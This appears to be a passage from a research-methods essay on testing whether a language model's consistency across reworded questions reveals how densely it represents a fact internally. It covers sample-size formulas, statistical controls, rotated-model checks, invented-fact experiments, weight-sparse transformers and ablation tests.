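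### How many questions

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a correlation of *r* and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.842}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

A study would need 783 questions to detect a correlation of 0.1, 194 to detect 0.2 and 85 to detect 0.3. Each control variable raises the number required by one, so a study with five controls would need 788 questions to detect 0.1.

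Unreliable measures raise the number, because noise weakens the observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.1 appears as 0.077, and detecting it takes about 1,300 questions. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but that estimate applies to perfect instruments, and a person questioning Model A has only the imperfect score.

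Testing six models on the same 788 questions doesn't provide 4,728 independent observations, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Researchers should report the correlation for each model and then combine the results by family.

A correlation of 0.1 would also be far too small to support a conclusion about Morocco. If both measures follow bell curves, whichever of two randomly chosen questions got more consistent answers would have the denser representation 53% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 67%, and with 0.9 to 86%. The sample size lets researchers detect a weak relationship, but it doesn't make the relationship strong enough to use.

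### What consistency adds

Suppose the correlation between consistency and density turns out to be 0.30. Both might depend on how often the fact appears in the training text. The partial correlation removes what a third variable *z* can explain:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If frequency has a correlation of 0.5 with each measure, controlling for it reduces the correlation between the two measures from 0.30 to a partial correlation of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.07.

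The study should control for at least five variables:

- accuracy, because correct answers agree with one another
- confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen answer
- perplexity, because unfamiliar wording may affect both measures
- frequency of the fact in the training text, which requires models whose text is public
- prompt length, which can change hidden states whatever the subject

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much a control can matter. It tested whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict whether the answer will be correct. Once the researcher controlled for question difficulty, the hidden states added little to comparisons between different questions, but they still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question.

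Researchers could also compare models within each question, checking whether those with denser representations, relative to their own averages, answer more consistently. This would control for the question's difficulty and anything else about it that stays the same across models.

Controls can also remove a real effect. If dense representations made a model confident, and confidence made its answers consistent, then controlling for confidence would hide density's effect. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without each control. If the correlation disappears only when they control for confidence, density may still matter, but an outsider who can see the model's probabilities can use those instead of asking ten reformulations of a question.

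Finally, researchers should test whether the controls predict density better for new questions when consistency is added, much as Schiekiera and colleagues tested behaviour on unseen words.

### A rotated copy as a control

A positive result in ordinary models would not solve the identifiability problem. To examine that problem directly, researchers can make a rotated copy of a test model, check that it gives the same probabilities as the original apart from rounding errors, and then repeat the density measurement.

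After a random rotation, the largest 10% of coordinates would hold about 44% of the energy for almost every question, as in random noise. The differences in activation density between questions would mostly vanish, along with any correlation between density and consistency.

A measure that fails this control cannot be inferred from outputs alone. Inferring it also requires assuming that the developer trained the model in the usual way and did not change its coordinates. That assumption can fail in practice, because a company could switch to a rotated copy of the model to save memory without users noticing anything beyond small rounding effects.

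Rotation doesn't change density in the other senses, so each sense needs its own control. The control should change density in the chosen sense while keeping the model's outputs the same. For example, researchers could stretch a coordinate to change neighbourhood density, or duplicate neurons to change redundancy.

### Invented facts

Observational studies can't separate density from everything that comes with familiarity. Researchers can get closer by training models on facts that they have made up. They might invent 3,200 countries, give each a capital with a random name, and assign the countries at random to four groups of 800:

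| | One wording | Twenty wordings |
|---|---|---|
| **20 occurrences** | The same sentence 20 times | Each of 20 sentences once |
| **200 occurrences** | The same sentence 200 times | Each of 20 sentences ten times |

Researchers would then ask about each capital in wordings absent from the training text. Because the assignment is random, any difference between groups beyond chance must come from the number of occurrences or wordings. Training several models with the countries in different groups would cancel out any effect of particular names. Asking about a few countries that appear nowhere in the text would show what the models answer by default.

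If consistency rises with the number of wordings while density rises only with the number of occurrences, then consistency measures how varied the text was. If both rise together, researchers still need to check whether consistency and density correlate within each group, where data coverage is the same for every country. Such a correlation would be good evidence for the inference, and 800 countries per group are enough to detect a correlation of 0.1.

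This design has two weaknesses. Small models trained on artificial text may store facts differently from large ones. The differences in density may also be tiny, as they were in the networks that Jin and colleagues trained on artificial facts.

### Models built to be sparse

Changing the training text affects density only indirectly. Developers can also build models that differ in sparsity by design, which would provide the known groups. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, eventually leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

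Sparse weights are distinct from the five senses of density but related to them. A model with so few connections has less opportunity to spread a concept over many coordinates. Gao and colleagues found that the hidden states passed between layers became sparser as the weights did. They measured this by kurtosis, which is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance, so the rest of the network did not contain an adequate backup.

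One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

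Researchers could compare the consistency of two matched models, one sparse and one dense. They would reformulate each task by renaming variables, adding comments or changing the quoted text, and measure how often each model's answers stay correct. If the two models were equally consistent, researchers could not use consistency to tell which one was dense.

Gao and colleagues found a circuit in a sparse model that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100, so they predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The sparse and dense models also largely agreed on which tokens were hard to predict. Models with very different internal densities can therefore share both abilities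 and mistakes, although this evidence comes from small models and one programming language.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a sparse version of a leading chatbot. But small models could still be tested with questions in ordinary language. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and such a pair could also be taught invented facts.

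### Removing components and adding noise

A correlation doesn't show that density makes answers consistent. If density means redundancy, researchers can test the causal claim by removing components of the model, singly and in groups, and recording how much they must remove to change each answer. If the claim is right, they should have to remove more to change the answers that were consistent across wordings.

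The comparison has to match answers by their starting probability. Suppose the model is choosing between two cities, and the damage randomly shifts the difference between their scores with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that starts at 60% will change about 34% of the time, and one that starts at 99% will almost never change. Consistent answers usually have higher probabilities, so without matching they would seem robust even if the model had only one route to each.

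Researchers also need to check that they have damaged what they intended. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving a model's fluency and unrelated abilities and preserving properties closely related to the target. After removing a component that supports "Rabat", researchers should therefore test whether the model can still write normal sentences and name Morocco's currency. Removing random components of the same size gives a baseline. The test should also cover several question formats, since the answer may depend on different heads in each.

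Adding random noise to the weights can give the opposite result, even though it might seem like a gentler version of the same test. Suppose a single neuron has an input of 1 and incoming and outgoing weights of 1. If each weight receives independent noise with a small variance σ², the output has a variance of about 2σ². If the neuron is then duplicated and both outgoing weights are halved, noise in the incoming weights partly averages out and contributes only 0.5σ², but the two noisy outgoing weights contribute 2σ², so the total rises to about 2.5σ².

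Removing a neuron harms the duplicated network less, because the neuron's copy still supplies half of the original output, but noise disturbs the duplicated network more. Braun and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where networks with duplicated neurons tolerated weight noise better than networks enlarged in other ways, but worse than the original networks.

Slow degradation under noise therefore doesn't always indicate redundancy. Weight noise is more relevant to the size and arrangement of hidden vectors, which it constrains in linear networks. Researchers should decide in advance which kind of damage tests which sense of density, and how large the noise will be relative to each matrix's weights.

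### New model families and closed models

A relationship found in Llama and Qwen might not hold in Gemma. To test this, researchers fit the relationship on all model families but one, predict density in the family left out, and repeat this for each family. They should choose the layer and the scoring rule without using data from the family left out.

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared several language models on a sentence-completion task. Their predictions all correlated well with human behaviour, but their hidden states differed starkly. The correlations also came mainly from the more probable answers, so agreement on confident answers may hide differences elsewhere.

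Model size could make the score look valid when it isn't. *Coordinates of Capability* cites research which found that simple statistical factors tend to track model size instead of specific abilities. If large models had denser representations and also answered more consistently, a score could rank models correctly but be useless for comparing how one model represents Morocco and Burkina Faso. The test should therefore check whether the score predicts differences between questions within each model.

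A validation study should also compare consistency with a simpler predictor, the same question's average density in the other model families. For maps of word meanings, averaging other models' hidden states worked much better than asking the target model. If the same holds for density, someone interested in Model A would do better to measure Models B and C than to ask Model A the ten questions.

Extending the inference to closed models would be reasonable if consistency predicted density about as well in new families as in the original ones, and predicted it better than the average of other models does. The test families would have to cover the sizes and post-training methods that the closed model could plausibly have. The closed model's answers would also have to come from the model itself, under known settings, because a service that searches the web can answer "Rabat" every time without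 the model having stored the fact.

Even then, the conclusion should be a probability. Suppose 70% of the most consistent questions in held-out model families had a density above their model's median. An outsider could then say that Model A's representation of Morocco has about a 70% chance of being denser than A's median, provided A resembles those models. Only someone with access to A's hidden states can check that resemblance. A developer could let an auditor measure density for a few hundred questions and publish its correlation with consistency, without releasing the weights.

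### Results that would count against the inference

A correlation near zero is informative only if both measures are reliable and the sample is large enough. With 788 questions and five controls, an estimate of 0 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07, which rules out even a correlation of 0.1. Several results would refute the inference for the chosen sense of density, at least in the kinds of model tested:

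- The correlation is close to zero in most families before any controls, or changes sign from one family to another.
- Within groups of invented facts with equal data coverage, the more consistent facts are no denser than the others.
- Sparse models are as consistent as dense models of equal accuracy, across easy and hard reformulations.

If the correlation exists but disappears when researchers control for frequency, consistency would still indirectly indicate density, but only because it indicates familiarity. If the removal test failed, that would be evidence against the claim that redundancy causes consistency, but the two might still occur together.

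Examples of stable answers with unstable internals count against the inference only if they are common and the instability is real. *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (2026) looks for such cases by asking models that accept images to choose between two captions. It examines the hidden state just before the answer and separates correct choices with a stable state from those with a sensitive one. Different captions naturally produce different hidden states, so the paper doesn't treat every shift as instability. It mainly compares the shift with the one under a lexical control. A study of the Morocco question would need a similar baseline, such as the shift between two questions that differ equally in wording but ask about different countries.
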